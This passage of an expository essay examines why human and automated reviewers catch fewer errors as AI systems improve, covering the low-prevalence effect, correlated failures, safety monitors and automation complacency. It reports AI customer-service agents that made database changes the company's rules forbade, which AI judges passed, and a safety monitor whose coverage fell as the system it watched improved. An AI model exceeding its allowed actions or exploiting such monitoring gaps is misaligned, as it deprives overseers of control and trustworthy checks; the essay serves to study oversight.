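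The low-prevalence effect is mainly a change in the criterion, which is how much evidence people need before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low prevalence (1% to 30%) and one near 50%. The criterion was 1.80 standard deviations stricter at low prevalence (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, differed by only 0.13, which was not statistically significant. Professionals shifted their criterion about as much as novices did.

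The standard deviations in this result measure how much people differ from one another, so a shift of 1.80 does not translate directly into a miss rate. The size of the shift is also much less certain than its direction, and 1.80 may be too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished, although Caruso and colleagues think differences in study design are a more likely reason. They could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

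If people can still tell errors from correct output, it should be possible to get them to report more errors without improving their eyesight or training. Kunar and colleagues did this by giving people false feedback. Participants with no medical training looked through 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer added by the researchers. After each block of images, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers but that this group's members were missing about 40%. The group then missed fewer cancers than a group that got no feedback, but it also raised more false alarms, and its ability to tell cancers from normal images was not reliably different. Telling another group that it was doing better than average made no difference.

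Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, concluded that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before identifying an item as a target, and stop searching sooner if they have found nothing. Eye-tracking studies support this account. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, cite work showing that people often never look directly at a rare target, and that when they do, they are more likely to dismiss it than they would a common one.

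A document reviewer who stops sooner is reducing effort as the economic models predict. The stricter criterion causes errors to be missed in a different way. A reviewer can read a wrong figure, feel some doubt about it and let it pass because the system is nearly always right. Making reviewers spend longer on each document would therefore address only part of the problem. Kunar and colleagues report that earlier experiments that forced people to slow down did little to reduce the effect.

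However, people differ greatly in how well they find rare targets. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) had 141 students search for a letter T among similar shapes, with a T in 10% of the displays. Students who searched longer before giving up were generally more accurate (correlation 0.79). Those who did well when half of the displays contained a T also tended to do well when it was rare.

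Dewis and colleagues propose instead that people miss rare targets because their minds wander when they seldom find anything. They gave 60 people a similar letter search, with targets in either 10% or 50% of displays, and regularly asked them whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Once the researchers accounted for mind-wandering in their statistical models, how often targets appeared added little to the predictions of who would miss a target.

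The evidence is less decisive than the paper's title suggests. In the model that best predicted misses, prevalence had no effect on mind wandering. If that were true, mind wandering could not explain why people miss more targets when targets are rare. In another analysis, prevalence affected misses both directly and through mind wandering, and Dewis and colleagues conclude that both routes probably matter. If mind wandering is a large part of the problem, breaks and variety might help reviewers more than reminders about how serious errors are.

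### How an ideal checker responds

It can be reasonable for a checker to demand more evidence when errors are rare. If 1 document in 1,000 is wrong, an odd-looking passage is far more likely to be a false alarm than it would be if 1 in 10 were wrong. Signal detection theory can be used to calculate the best threshold of evidence for a checker who knows the error rate and how harmful missed errors and false alarms are.

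Suppose the evidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for correct documents and on d′ for wrong ones. A piece of evidence x is then exp(d′ × x − d′²/2) times as likely to come from a wrong document as from a correct one. The checker should flag the document when this ratio is greater than

β = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)

The ratio reaches β at x = ln β/d′ + d′/2, and the checker misses every wrong document whose evidence falls below that point. The miss rate is therefore

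m = Φ(ln β/d′ − d′/2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. As p falls, β rises, so the miss rate rises even if d′ stays the same.

In the next example, d′ is 2. Each flagged document gets a second look, which costs $1 and always shows whether the document is wrong. Missing an error costs $1,000 more than catching it.

| Error rate | Correct documents flagged | Miss rate | Escaped errors, as a share of all documents | Total cost per document |
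|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 0.04% | 0.004% | $0.96 |
| 1% | 56% | 1.6% | 0.016% | $0.72 |
| 0.1% | 16% | 16% | 0.016% | $0.32 |
| 0.01% | 2% | 56% | 0.006% | $0.07 |

When 10% of documents are wrong, a second look takes so little effort compared with the harm of a miss that the checker flags almost everything, and only about 4 errors escape in every 100,000 documents. When 1% are wrong, the checker no longer takes a second look at documents that seem fine. The miss rate rises almost fortyfold while errors become ten times rarer, so four times as many escape. Between 1% and 0.1%, the miss rate rises about tenfold, which cancels out the drop in errors. Below 0.1%, the miss rate is already too high to rise tenfold again, so fewer errors escape.

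The total cost keeps falling as the system becomes more accurate. A correct document costs the checker at most $1 and a wrong one at least $1, so a more accurate system saves money even if the checker keeps the old criterion. Adjusting the criterion can only save more. As with the reviewers in the economic models, the extra missed errors are a problem mainly for people who suffer from them without sharing the savings. If each miss cost the checker $250 instead of $1,000, the checker's best miss rate at an error rate of 1% would rise from 1.6% to about 7%.

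The volunteers in the 2005 experiment look less careless by this standard. An ideal searcher who considered misses and false alarms equally bad, and had a 7% rate of each at 50% prevalence, would miss about 53% of targets at 1% prevalence, while the volunteers missed 30%. But in jobs such as cancer screening, a miss is far worse than a false alarm, and people who don't fully account for that difference will raise their criterion too much.

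Some evidence suggests that larger rewards only partly offset people's tendency to miss rare targets. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, cite an earlier experiment in which people weighed a target's value against its prevalence much as an ideal observer would. In their own experiments, larger rewards for finding rare targets reduced this tendency, but prevalence still had a stronger influence than reward. Kunar and colleagues found that people missed fewer cancers after reading about the medical importance of the task. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people search for letters but not for cancers, perhaps because those looking for cancers were already trying hard.

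### Why extra reviewers may not help

Having several people check the same output should cancel out their individual slips, but it does not cancel out a bias they all share. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average. The researchers then drew seven students' judgements of each image at random and took the majority view. The majority missed an even larger share than the average student, and that share grew as more votes were counted.

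The reason is simple arithmetic. If each of three people misses an error with probability q, and their mistakes are independent, the majority misses it with probability

q³ + 3q² × (1 − q)

If students err independently and all have the same miss rate, a majority vote misses fewer cancerous cells than a single student when that rate is below one half, and more when it is above. With a miss rate of 51.1%, a majority of seven would miss about 52.4%. Majority voting did reduce misses at the other prevalences, where the average student caught more than half of the cancerous cells.

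The harm comes from requiring a majority. If a single flag is enough to trigger a closer look, a second reviewer can only reduce the number of misses. Two independent reviewers who each miss 51.1% of errors would both miss 26%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because people tend to struggle with the same cases. There would also be more false alarms. Kunar and colleagues cite experiments in which having two people search the same image reduced the low-prevalence effect. A firm that adds reviewers to a highly accurate system should therefore not let the majority overrule the one person who has doubts. Another option is to change what reviewers expect. Epping and colleagues tried this in a field experiment by including more positive cases among those on which workers received feedback.

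### From searching pictures to reviewing documents

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people searching pictures, and most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues pooled had targets in 2% to 5% of cases. Those are plausible error rates for an automated system, but the studies compare them with a prevalence of about 50%, whereas a firm that buys a better system is more likely to see its error rate fall from 5% to 1%.

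How much the criterion would move in that case depends on whether people respond to the difference in prevalence or to the odds of an error. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. If that held at lower rates, going from 5% to 1% would shift it by only about 0.2 standard deviations. An ideal checker responds to the odds, and would move the criterion more than half as far between 5% and 1% as between 50% and 5%. Mitroff and Biggs's logarithmic pattern fits a response to the odds better. The pooled studies can't show which is right, because they all compare low prevalence with a rate near 50%, and none goes below 1%.

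Another difference is that people in many laboratory studies learn after every image whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that this feedback increased the shift by 0.97 standard deviations. Without it, the effect can disappear. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people search for a letter T present in either 80% or 20% of displays. The 106 people who got feedback missed more targets at the lower prevalence. The 98 who got none showed no reliable change in misses and raised more false alarms.

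When people sort things into categories, rarity can have the opposite effect and lead them to count more things as members of the rare category. Levari and colleagues showed people dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each one was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue. Their judgments of threatening faces and unethical research proposals broadened in the same way. Levari and colleagues called this *prevalence-induced concept change*. A reviewer who behaved this way would start objecting to wording they used to accept as drafts improved. The extra objections would take time, but the reviewer would not miss more errors.

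In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues produced both effects with the same dots. Half of the dots were blue for the first 200 trials, then 10% for the next 400. People who received feedback became stricter about what counted as blue, while those who received none became more lenient. They suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "no" more often and try to compensate, whereas people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious about saying "yes".

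People can miss rare targets even when nobody tells them whether each decision was right, as in document review. Dewis and colleagues found more misses at low prevalence without giving feedback. The students in Epping and colleagues' analysis had no feedback during the main part of the experiment, and they missed half of the cancerous cells. The researchers did tell them before each block how rare those cells were. Firms often tell reviewers how accurate a system is, which could have the same effect.

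Reviewers also get one-sided feedback from the work itself. They find out at once when a figure they questioned and looked up was correct, but they may never hear about a wrong figure they let through. If Lyu and colleagues' explanation is right, seeing their false alarms but not their misses should make reviewers more reluctant to flag figures.

Few studies have directly tested the low-prevalence effect with written material, and hardly any with computer code. One of the closest is Sawyer and Hancock's *Hacking The Human*, which tested whether attackers could exploit the effect in email. Filters that block malicious messages create the same problem as an improving AI system, because the better they work, the fewer bad messages people encounter. According to a summary by Kaspersky, a security company, 33 students handled email in which 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages were malicious. The rarer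 these messages were, the harder they were for students to spot, and the relationship was closer to logarithmic than linear. The percentages tested are realistic error rates for document review, but the sample is very small.

*Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* describes a survey experiment, and a replication with incentives, in which people saw feeds of mostly true or mostly false news headlines. They made more mistakes, and made them faster, on whichever kind was rarer. Someone used to true headlines was therefore more likely to believe a false one, and a reviewer of a very accurate system might make a similar mistake. Children seem to adjust in a similar way. In *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, Orticio, Meyer and Kidd found that the more false statements children aged four to seven had heard, the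 more evidence they gathered before accepting a new claim.

Unlike people searching an X-ray, document reviewers can often look up the answer. Comparing a figure with its source separates right from wrong much better than judging whether it looks plausible. If d′ in the ideal checker's example is 4 instead of 2, the number of escaped errors falls with the error rate, from about 7 per 100,000 documents at 10% to 5 at 1%, 2 at 0.1% and fewer than 1 at 0.01%. As errors become rarer, the checker still requires stronger evidence before flagging one, but few errors look enough like correct output to escape as a result.

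## Why the errors that remain are harder to recognise

The ideal checker in the last example gets, on average, the same amount of evidence from a wrong document however many errors the system makes. In practice, improving a system changes which errors it makes as well as how many. Developers fix the mistakes that they or their users notice, and software filters block the ones they can detect, so the mistakes that remain tend to be hard for people and filters to detect.

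### Removing the obvious errors first

Suppose a system makes two kinds of error, but never both in the same document. Obvious errors, such as a garbled paragraph, appear in 4% of documents, and reviewers catch 95% of these errors. Subtle errors, such as a wrong but plausible figure, appear in 1% of documents, and reviewers catch 30%. Reviewers therefore miss obvious errors in 0.2% of all documents and subtle errors in 0.7%, so 0.9% of documents still contain an error after review.

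If developers eliminate every obvious error, the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, but the share of documents that go out wrong falls by less than a quarter, to 0.7%. Reviewers now catch only 30% of all errors, down from 82%, although they are as good at finding each kind of error as before.

The new system might also make more subtle errors than the old one. For example, it might guess a figure where the old system left a gap. If subtle errors rise to 1.5% of documents while the obvious ones disappear, 1.05% of documents go out with errors, more than at the start. The break-even point is a subtle error rate of about 1.3%.

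| System | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Error rate | Catch rate | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4% | 1% | 5% | 82% | 0.90% |
| No obvious errors | 0% | 1% | 1% | 30% | 0.70% |
| No obvious errors, more subtle ones | 0% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 30% | 1.05% |
| Half as many subtle errors | 4% | 0.5% | 4.5% | 88% | 0.55% |

In the last row, developers halve the subtle errors and leave the obvious ones unchanged. Accuracy hardly changes, but escaped errors fall by almost 40%. A firm choosing on accuracy alone would rank this system last of the three new ones, even though it lets through the fewest errors.

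The same reasoning works for any number of error types. If type i affects a share pᵢ of outputs and reviewers miss a share mᵢ of those errors, the escaped error rate is the sum of pᵢ × mᵢ. If an improvement removes a share rᵢ of each type, the overall error rate falls by the average of the rᵢ weighted by pᵢ, and the escaped error rate falls by the average weighted by pᵢ × mᵢ. The escaped error rate falls by a smaller percentage than the overall rate when developers mostly remove errors that reviewers would have caught.

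If a more accurate system mostly removes errors that reviewers would have caught anyway, most of the accuracy gain can be wasted. But removing errors can't by itself cause more of them to get past reviewers. For that to happen, the new system has to make new errors that reviewers miss, or reviewers have to get worse at catching the old ones. In the example, once the obvious errors were gone, the catch rate for subtle errors would have to fall from 30% to below 10% before more documents went out with errors than at the start. It might fall that far if reviewers also checked less because errors had become rare.

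*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) describes an extreme form of this selection. Engineers sometimes write two programs for the same job, run both on the same inputs, and investigate whenever the outputs differ. This exposes a fault when only one program is wrong, but not when both give the same wrong answer. In the worst case, where the programs always give the same wrong answer when both fail, this testing makes each program more reliable but doesn't reduce how often they fail together. After enough testing, they would fail on exactly the same inputs.

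A firm that improves its system using its reviewers' corrections does something similar, because the corrections include only errors that reviewers caught. Removing these errors saves the reviewers work, but they may still miss the errors they missed before. The comparison is exact only if reviewers miss the same errors every time. If they catch a recurring error 30% of the time, it will eventually appear among the corrections and developers can then fix every instance, so the only errors that remain indefinitely are those that no reviewer ever recognises.

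Training a model on people's ratings can have the same effect, because raters can only mark down the errors they notice. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that raters under time pressure make mistakes that training passes on to the model, and that this can reward output that only looks good. They give this as a reason for their study but did not test it.

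Subtle errors may also do more harm when reviewers miss them. A client will probably notice a garbled paragraph and ask for a new copy, but is more likely to act on a plausible wrong figure.

### When the system and the reviewer find the same cases hard

Engineers met a version of this problem when they tried to make software safer by having different programmers write the same program. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, and programmers tend to make mistakes on the same ones, even if they never speak to each other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that the programs will therefore usually fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, if two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, independence would mean that both fail on only one input in a million, but the actual rate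 is usually higher.

Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two programmers working separately will both get x wrong with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average failure rate and Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much the difficulty of inputs varies. A variance can't be negative, so on average the programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard. Suppose programs fail 1% of the time on easy inputs, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and 41% of the time on the rest. Each program then fails on 5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.25% of inputs. They actually do so on about 1.7%, nearly seven times as many.

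Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs written by different methods, which may not find the same inputs hard. Later, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, took up the idea of diversity for a person working with a machine. For a system and its reviewer, the formula becomes

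P(both fail) = p_M × p_H + Cov(θ_M, θ_H)

Here θ_M(x) is the probability that the machine gets case x wrong, and θ_H(x) is the probability that the human reviewer would miss an error in that case. Their averages over all cases are p_M and p_H. The last term is the *covariance* of θ_M and θ_H, which is positive if the machine tends to err in the cases where the reviewer tends to miss errors.

The left-hand side is the rate of escaped errors. Dividing it by the machine's error rate gives the miss rate:

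m = p_H + Cov(θ_M, θ_H)/p_M

Some cases are both more likely to cause a machine error and more likely to get past the reviewer. The covariance between these two probabilities measures how strongly they rise together across cases. If the machine's error rate falls and this covariance does not fall in proportion, the reviewer misses a larger share of the remaining errors, even though the reviewer is no worse at any particular case.

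The two kinds of error from the earlier example show how this can happen. Suppose four documents in five are simple, and reviewers would miss 5% of the errors in them. The rest are complicated, and reviewers would miss 70%. Averaged over all documents, p_H is 18%. The original system gets 5% of each kind of document wrong. Its errors are no more common where reviewers struggle, so the covariance is zero and the escaped error rate is 5% × 18% = 0.9%.

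The improved system gets every simple document right but 5% of the complicated ones wrong. Its overall error rate is 1%, so a firm that assumed independence would expect 0.18% of documents to go out with errors. The true figure is 0.7%, because the covariance is now 0.52%. A firm that kept using the reviewer catch rate it measured before the upgrade would underestimate escaped errors by a factor of almost four.

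A machine and a person may struggle with the same cases for many reasons. A bad scan can hide a digit from both, an ambiguous clause can mislead both, or both may rely on the same faulty source. Popov and Littlewood give the example of programming teams that work separately but receive the same wrong instruction. Popov and Littlewood also prove that if two programs come from the same development process, testing both with the same set of tests leaves them more likely to fail together, on average, than testing each with its own set. A firm that uses one collection of past mistakes both to improve its system and to train its reviewers may likewise make both better at catching the same errors.

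But the covariance can also be negative. Littlewood and Miller showed that programs developed by different methods can, in theory, fail together less often than independent ones would. For example, a system might misread handwriting that any human reviewer can read, while the reviewer overlooks arithmetic slips that the system never makes. The reviewer then catches more errors than the formula for independent failures would predict, and is worth keeping even if the system is more accurate overall.

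### A safety monitor for a car that learns

When people catch fewer errors after a system improves, it is hard to tell whether they have become less attentive or the errors have become harder to recognise. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, avoided this difficulty by studying one machine checking another. In their simulation, a neural network drives a car. A separate safety monitor scans for obstacles with its own laser sensor and brakes if it detects that the network is about to crash the car.

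A monitor's coverage is the share of dangerous situations that it detects and deals with, which corresponds to the catch rate. Terrosi and colleagues argue that measuring coverage once and then multiplying the share the monitor misses by the rate at which the car gets into danger doesn't work, because coverage depends on the network. As the network learns, the car may get into danger less often, but increasingly in ways that the monitor can't handle.

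To test this, Terrosi and colleagues saved the network at several stages of its training and had each version drive the same scenarios without the monitor. In most such comparisons, switching the monitor on changes the drive, so the same danger may never arise. They therefore recorded each drive and replayed it exactly, letting the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. This showed which of the network's crashes the monitor would have prevented.

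They found that improving the network could make the monitor less effective. Further training could even make the network a safer driver by itself but the car less safe with the monitor switched on. Unlike a person, the monitor can't get bored or come to trust the network, so the explanation must lie in the situations it had to deal with.

Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the problem can exist. Their car was primitive, and they stopped training the network while it still drove badly, so the results do not show how often the problem would arise in real vehicles. They also left out crashes that the monitor might cause by braking unnecessarily.

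### Errors that give no warning

People often rely on visible signs of trouble to decide whether to look more closely. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people short Python programming tasks and an AI agent that wrote the code. In some tasks the agent's code was correct. In others it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, with a comment that pointed out the problem. In the rest it had a silent defect, which the tests did not detect. Participants were told that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

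Participants readily noticed the visible failures, where a comment revealed the problem. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects, and in 34 of the other 43 cases they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants tried to check the code beyond running the supplied tests, but in 23 cases this was only a general check, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. One task was to work out a member's balance from a list of charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or trying a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of these they did not realise what it meant.

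How subtle an error is depends on the person checking as well as on the error. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, while the six beginners fixed 17%. Participants also fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. A single catch rate for "subtle errors", like the 30% in the example, therefore hides large differences between people and between tasks.

Obvious errors may remind people to check. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had contained a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If that difference is real, a system's subtle errors become harder to catch once it stops making obvious ones. But the evidence is weak, because only six people were in the second group, and participants overall did about as well on silent defects before seeing a visible failure (39%) as after (40%).

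Obvious errors may also affect how much people trust a system. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, cites earlier work in which people distrusted object detectors that failed on images that looked easy, and underestimated how reliable they were. In Müller's own experiments, people's ratings of a simulated AI that highlighted pedestrians near railway tracks depended partly on how plausible its mistakes were. A system that fails only on hard cases might earn more trust than its accuracy justifies. But these studies measured people's opinions of the AI, and people who think highly of a system don't necessarily check it less.

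### When people see the AI's answer first

Shi and colleagues measured how much people's errors overlap with an AI's. They collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI, such as whether a factual claim is true, whether a robot's plan is dangerous or whether a chatbot is lying. For each question they took the most common answer from a group of three. Without help, the groups got 62.5% of the questions right, and Anthropic's Sonnet model got 65.3%.

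The groups and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 13%, so the covariance was about 9 percentage points. Even so, the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions. Anyone who could always tell which of the two to believe would have got 78% right.

Other groups saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order, with a short reason for each. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But the groups' accuracy rose by 7.3 points on questions that Sonnet got right when it answered alone, and fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on those it got wrong. This made the groups much less useful as a check on Sonnet, and both were now wrong on about 28% of questions.

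A second kind of help had a similar effect. Google's Gemini divided each question into parts and suggested answers to the parts where its confidence was high. The groups' overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but their accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Both kinds of help also made people worse at recognising unsafe detailed plans and better at recognising safe ones.

When Sonnet's top answer was wrong, people who chose from a list of several options rarely picked the right one. Where the list contained the right answer, they picked it only 11% of the time in a set of questions about lying and 16% of the time in a set about emotional intelligence.

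The comparison is observational. Shi and colleagues collected the answers with and without help in separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people to these at random, so some of the difference could come from who took part. The AI helpers could not search the web, but the comparison models could on two of the eight datasets, so people may have received worse advice on those questions. Nobody made the AI more accurate between conditions, so the results are only indirect evidence about what happens when accuracy improves.

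The order of work may matter, because reviewers who form their own view before seeing the system's answer should share fewer of its mistakes. Shi and colleagues propose testing this, and cite an earlier study in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. But writing an answer first takes longer than reading one, so a firm that asks for it on every document loses much of the time the system was supposed to save.

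Software can also decide when to use the person's answer instead of the AI's. Shi and colleagues tried this with 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even with the best-performing rule for each combination, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than when always using the more accurate of the two. The people and the AI could have corrected many of each other's mistakes, but neither side's confidence was a good enough guide to when it was wrong.

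### AI systems as checkers

A firm could instead have a second AI check the first. An AI does not get tired, and it can read every document in full for a few cents. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that this creates false confidence, because the two systems share blind spots. The extent of the overlap has to be measured, and it varies with the systems and the task.

In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between the errors of people and a model. At least one of the two models was right on 74.9% of questions. When a model was paired with a group of people, at least one of the two was right on 78% to 79%. Adding people therefore helped more than adding a second model, although the people were no more accurate than the models.

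The case for AI checkers looks stronger in Litvak (2026), *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, which tested eleven AI systems and configurations on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. The best found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but all eleven together found 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from differences between the systems.

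Even so, the systems missed the same errors far more often than they would have by chance. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all eleven missing an average error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and together they would almost certainly have found all 100. The seven errors that they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures, which left no mistake in the text for a checker to find. Without that statement, readers can't rule out that the authors reported only the results they liked.

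The models solved Litvak's first test straight away because the planted errors were so basic. Litvak then replaced them with harder ones, often by deleting text. The score of 71 therefore measures performance on errors chosen partly because AI systems struggled with them. Nobody knows how closely these resemble the errors in real papers, so the systems might find a larger or smaller share of those.

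Litvak did not measure false alarms. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, including duplicates and perhaps some valid criticisms of the original papers. Someone would have to sort through these, and a person who finds that most are wrong or trivial may start to dismiss the good ones. Pooling AI checkers can raise the catch rate considerably, but it leaves some of the checking to whoever sorts the comments.

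A checker can also fail because it looks at the wrong evidence. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) examines AI agents that handled customer requests for a simulated airline and retailer. In 11 episodes, human annotators confirmed that an agent had changed the database in a way the company's rules did not allow, such as by cancelling a booking that the customer had no right to cancel. An AI judge that read the conversations passed at least 10 of the 11, and a judge using a stronger model still passed 6. The agent had been polite and the customer had got what they wanted, so there was little sign in the conversation that anything was wrong.

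When the first judge assessed the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so asking it again would have been almost pointless. A simple rule did better than either judge. It compared whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the database had changed, and it caught all 11 violations.

The benchmark gave the rule the right answer to the first question, which a real company would usually not have. When Im gave the stronger judge the company's policy document, it also caught all 11 violations, but it wrongly failed most of the episodes in which the agent had acted correctly. With only 11 violations, the exact figures mean little. Still, the rule worked without being more sophisticated than the judges because it used information that a pleasant conversation could not obscure. For the same reason, a firm choosing a second checker might do better with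 a simple program that compares each figure with its source than with another powerful model that reads the same draft.

### Proofs and the statements they prove

Formal proof checking avoids most of this problem. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. It rejects an invalid step that would fool an expert just as it rejects an obvious mistake. In the covariance formula, θ_H is zero for every invalid step, so it doesn't matter which steps are hard for the system. Unless the checker has a bug, an AI that gets better at writing persuasive but faulty proofs will not get more of them accepted.

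The checker can't test whether the statement being proved is the one the user wanted. Suppose a firm asks an AI for a program that sorts a list, along with a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the proof is valid even though the program is useless. The firm should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input, and only someone who understands what the program is for can notice this omission. The seven errors that defeated Litvak's systems were also omissions.

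Selection can make mistranslations more common among proved statements than among all the translations an AI produces. Suppose the AI translates a claim into formal language in several ways and tries to prove each version. A version that accidentally makes the claim easier is more likely to be proved. A reviewer who takes the proof as a sign that the translation is correct will therefore trust statements that need extra care.

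However, the reviewer has much less to read. The statement and its definitions may fill a page when the proof fills hundreds, so the reviewer can spend the time saved on that page. Few business documents can be checked as strictly as a proof, but parts of them come close. A program can recompute every total in a financial report and catch a wrong one however plausible it looks, though a person still has to decide whether the report adds up the right things.

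## What experiments with more and less accurate aids found

People still check most of the work that no program can verify. The mechanisms described so far don't establish whether their results get better or worse when the system improves. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that give people more or less accurate aids for the same task. People usually get better results with the more accurate aid, although they often watch it less closely. The best-known exception is an experiment with recruiters, but it provides only weak evidence that better AI made decisions worse.

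In the pooled experiments, people working with a strong AI did worse than the AI alone. But those experiments didn't compare better AIs with worse ones, so they can't show whether an upgrade helps.

### Watching a system that seldom fails

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people a computer flight simulation. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation was meant to detect malfunctions, and they had to notice when it missed one. The share of malfunctions it detected was constant for some participants, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant automation noticed far fewer of its failures than those whose automation switched.

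That comparison is between steady and changing reliability, so it doesn't show that people watch a more reliable system less closely. The effect also depended on workload. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very well, however reliable the automation was. A reviewer who only checks may therefore be less likely to miss errors than one who checks between other jobs.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007) compared different levels of reliability in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. As the system became more reliable, they trusted it more and monitored it less well. They also monitored less well as they gained experience and when the displays took more mental effort to read.

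These studies measured how well people noticed the automation's failures. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) looked instead at how well people and automation performed together, in *Separation Management*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They pooled 12 studies that compared people using an imperfect aid with people using none, and found that more reliable aids brought larger benefits. They estimated that an aid has to be right about 65% of the time before it helps (95% confidence interval 39% to 72%). Wickens and Dixon had reached a similar figure in 2007 from 16 studies, using a less formal method.

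An upward trend across studies suggests that people's weaker monitoring does not usually cancel out the benefit of a more accurate aid, though performance could still be lower with the most accurate aids.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports a similar balance between help and harm in a study where 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated how concerned they were about patients in ten past intensive-care cases. Compared with working without AI, they did 53% to 67% better when its predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. If every prediction were one of these two kinds, the AI would have to be right between 59% and 69% of the time to improve the average result. The researchers think the predictions changed how the nurses thought about the patients, rather than making them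 put in less effort.

### When fewer false alarms help

Some aids raise an alarm when they detect a problem and leave the rest to the person. A more accurate aid of this kind can make people more responsive, because they have less reason to ignore its alarms. Psychologists use the term "cry wolf" effect when people respond less after repeated false alarms.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared false alarms with misses. In the experiment, 32 students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge showed a failure in 40 of the 80 scored trials. One group's aid sounded an alarm for every failure but also gave 32 false alarms. Another group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both aids were right 60% of the time.

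False alarms harmed performance more than misses did. Students whose aid gave false alarms had a sensitivity (d′) of 2.04, compared with 2.61 for those whose aid missed failures, 3.03 for those with no aid and 3.20 for those with a perfect one. They also followed the target less accurately than students with a perfect aid, even when their aid was silent. They kept checking the gauge at those times, although the aid never missed a failure.

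Participants still responded to 93% of the aid's true alarms, so few of them can have been ignoring it. Students whose aid missed most failures caught about 95% of the failures it missed, and an aid that unreliable gives people little reason to relax.

False alarms are especially common when an aid looks for something rare. Suppose 1 document in 1,000 is wrong, and a program flags 99% of wrong documents and 1% of correct ones. Only about 9% of the documents it flags are actually wrong. If developers reduce false alarms to 0.1% of correct documents, about half of the flagged documents are wrong. The program detects no more errors, but reviewers have much more reason to take each flag seriously, so the whole workflow may catch more. *Humans and Automation*, a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, notes that designers often overlook this arithmetic when they set an alarm's sensitivity, and that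 people commonly stop using aids that give false alarms.

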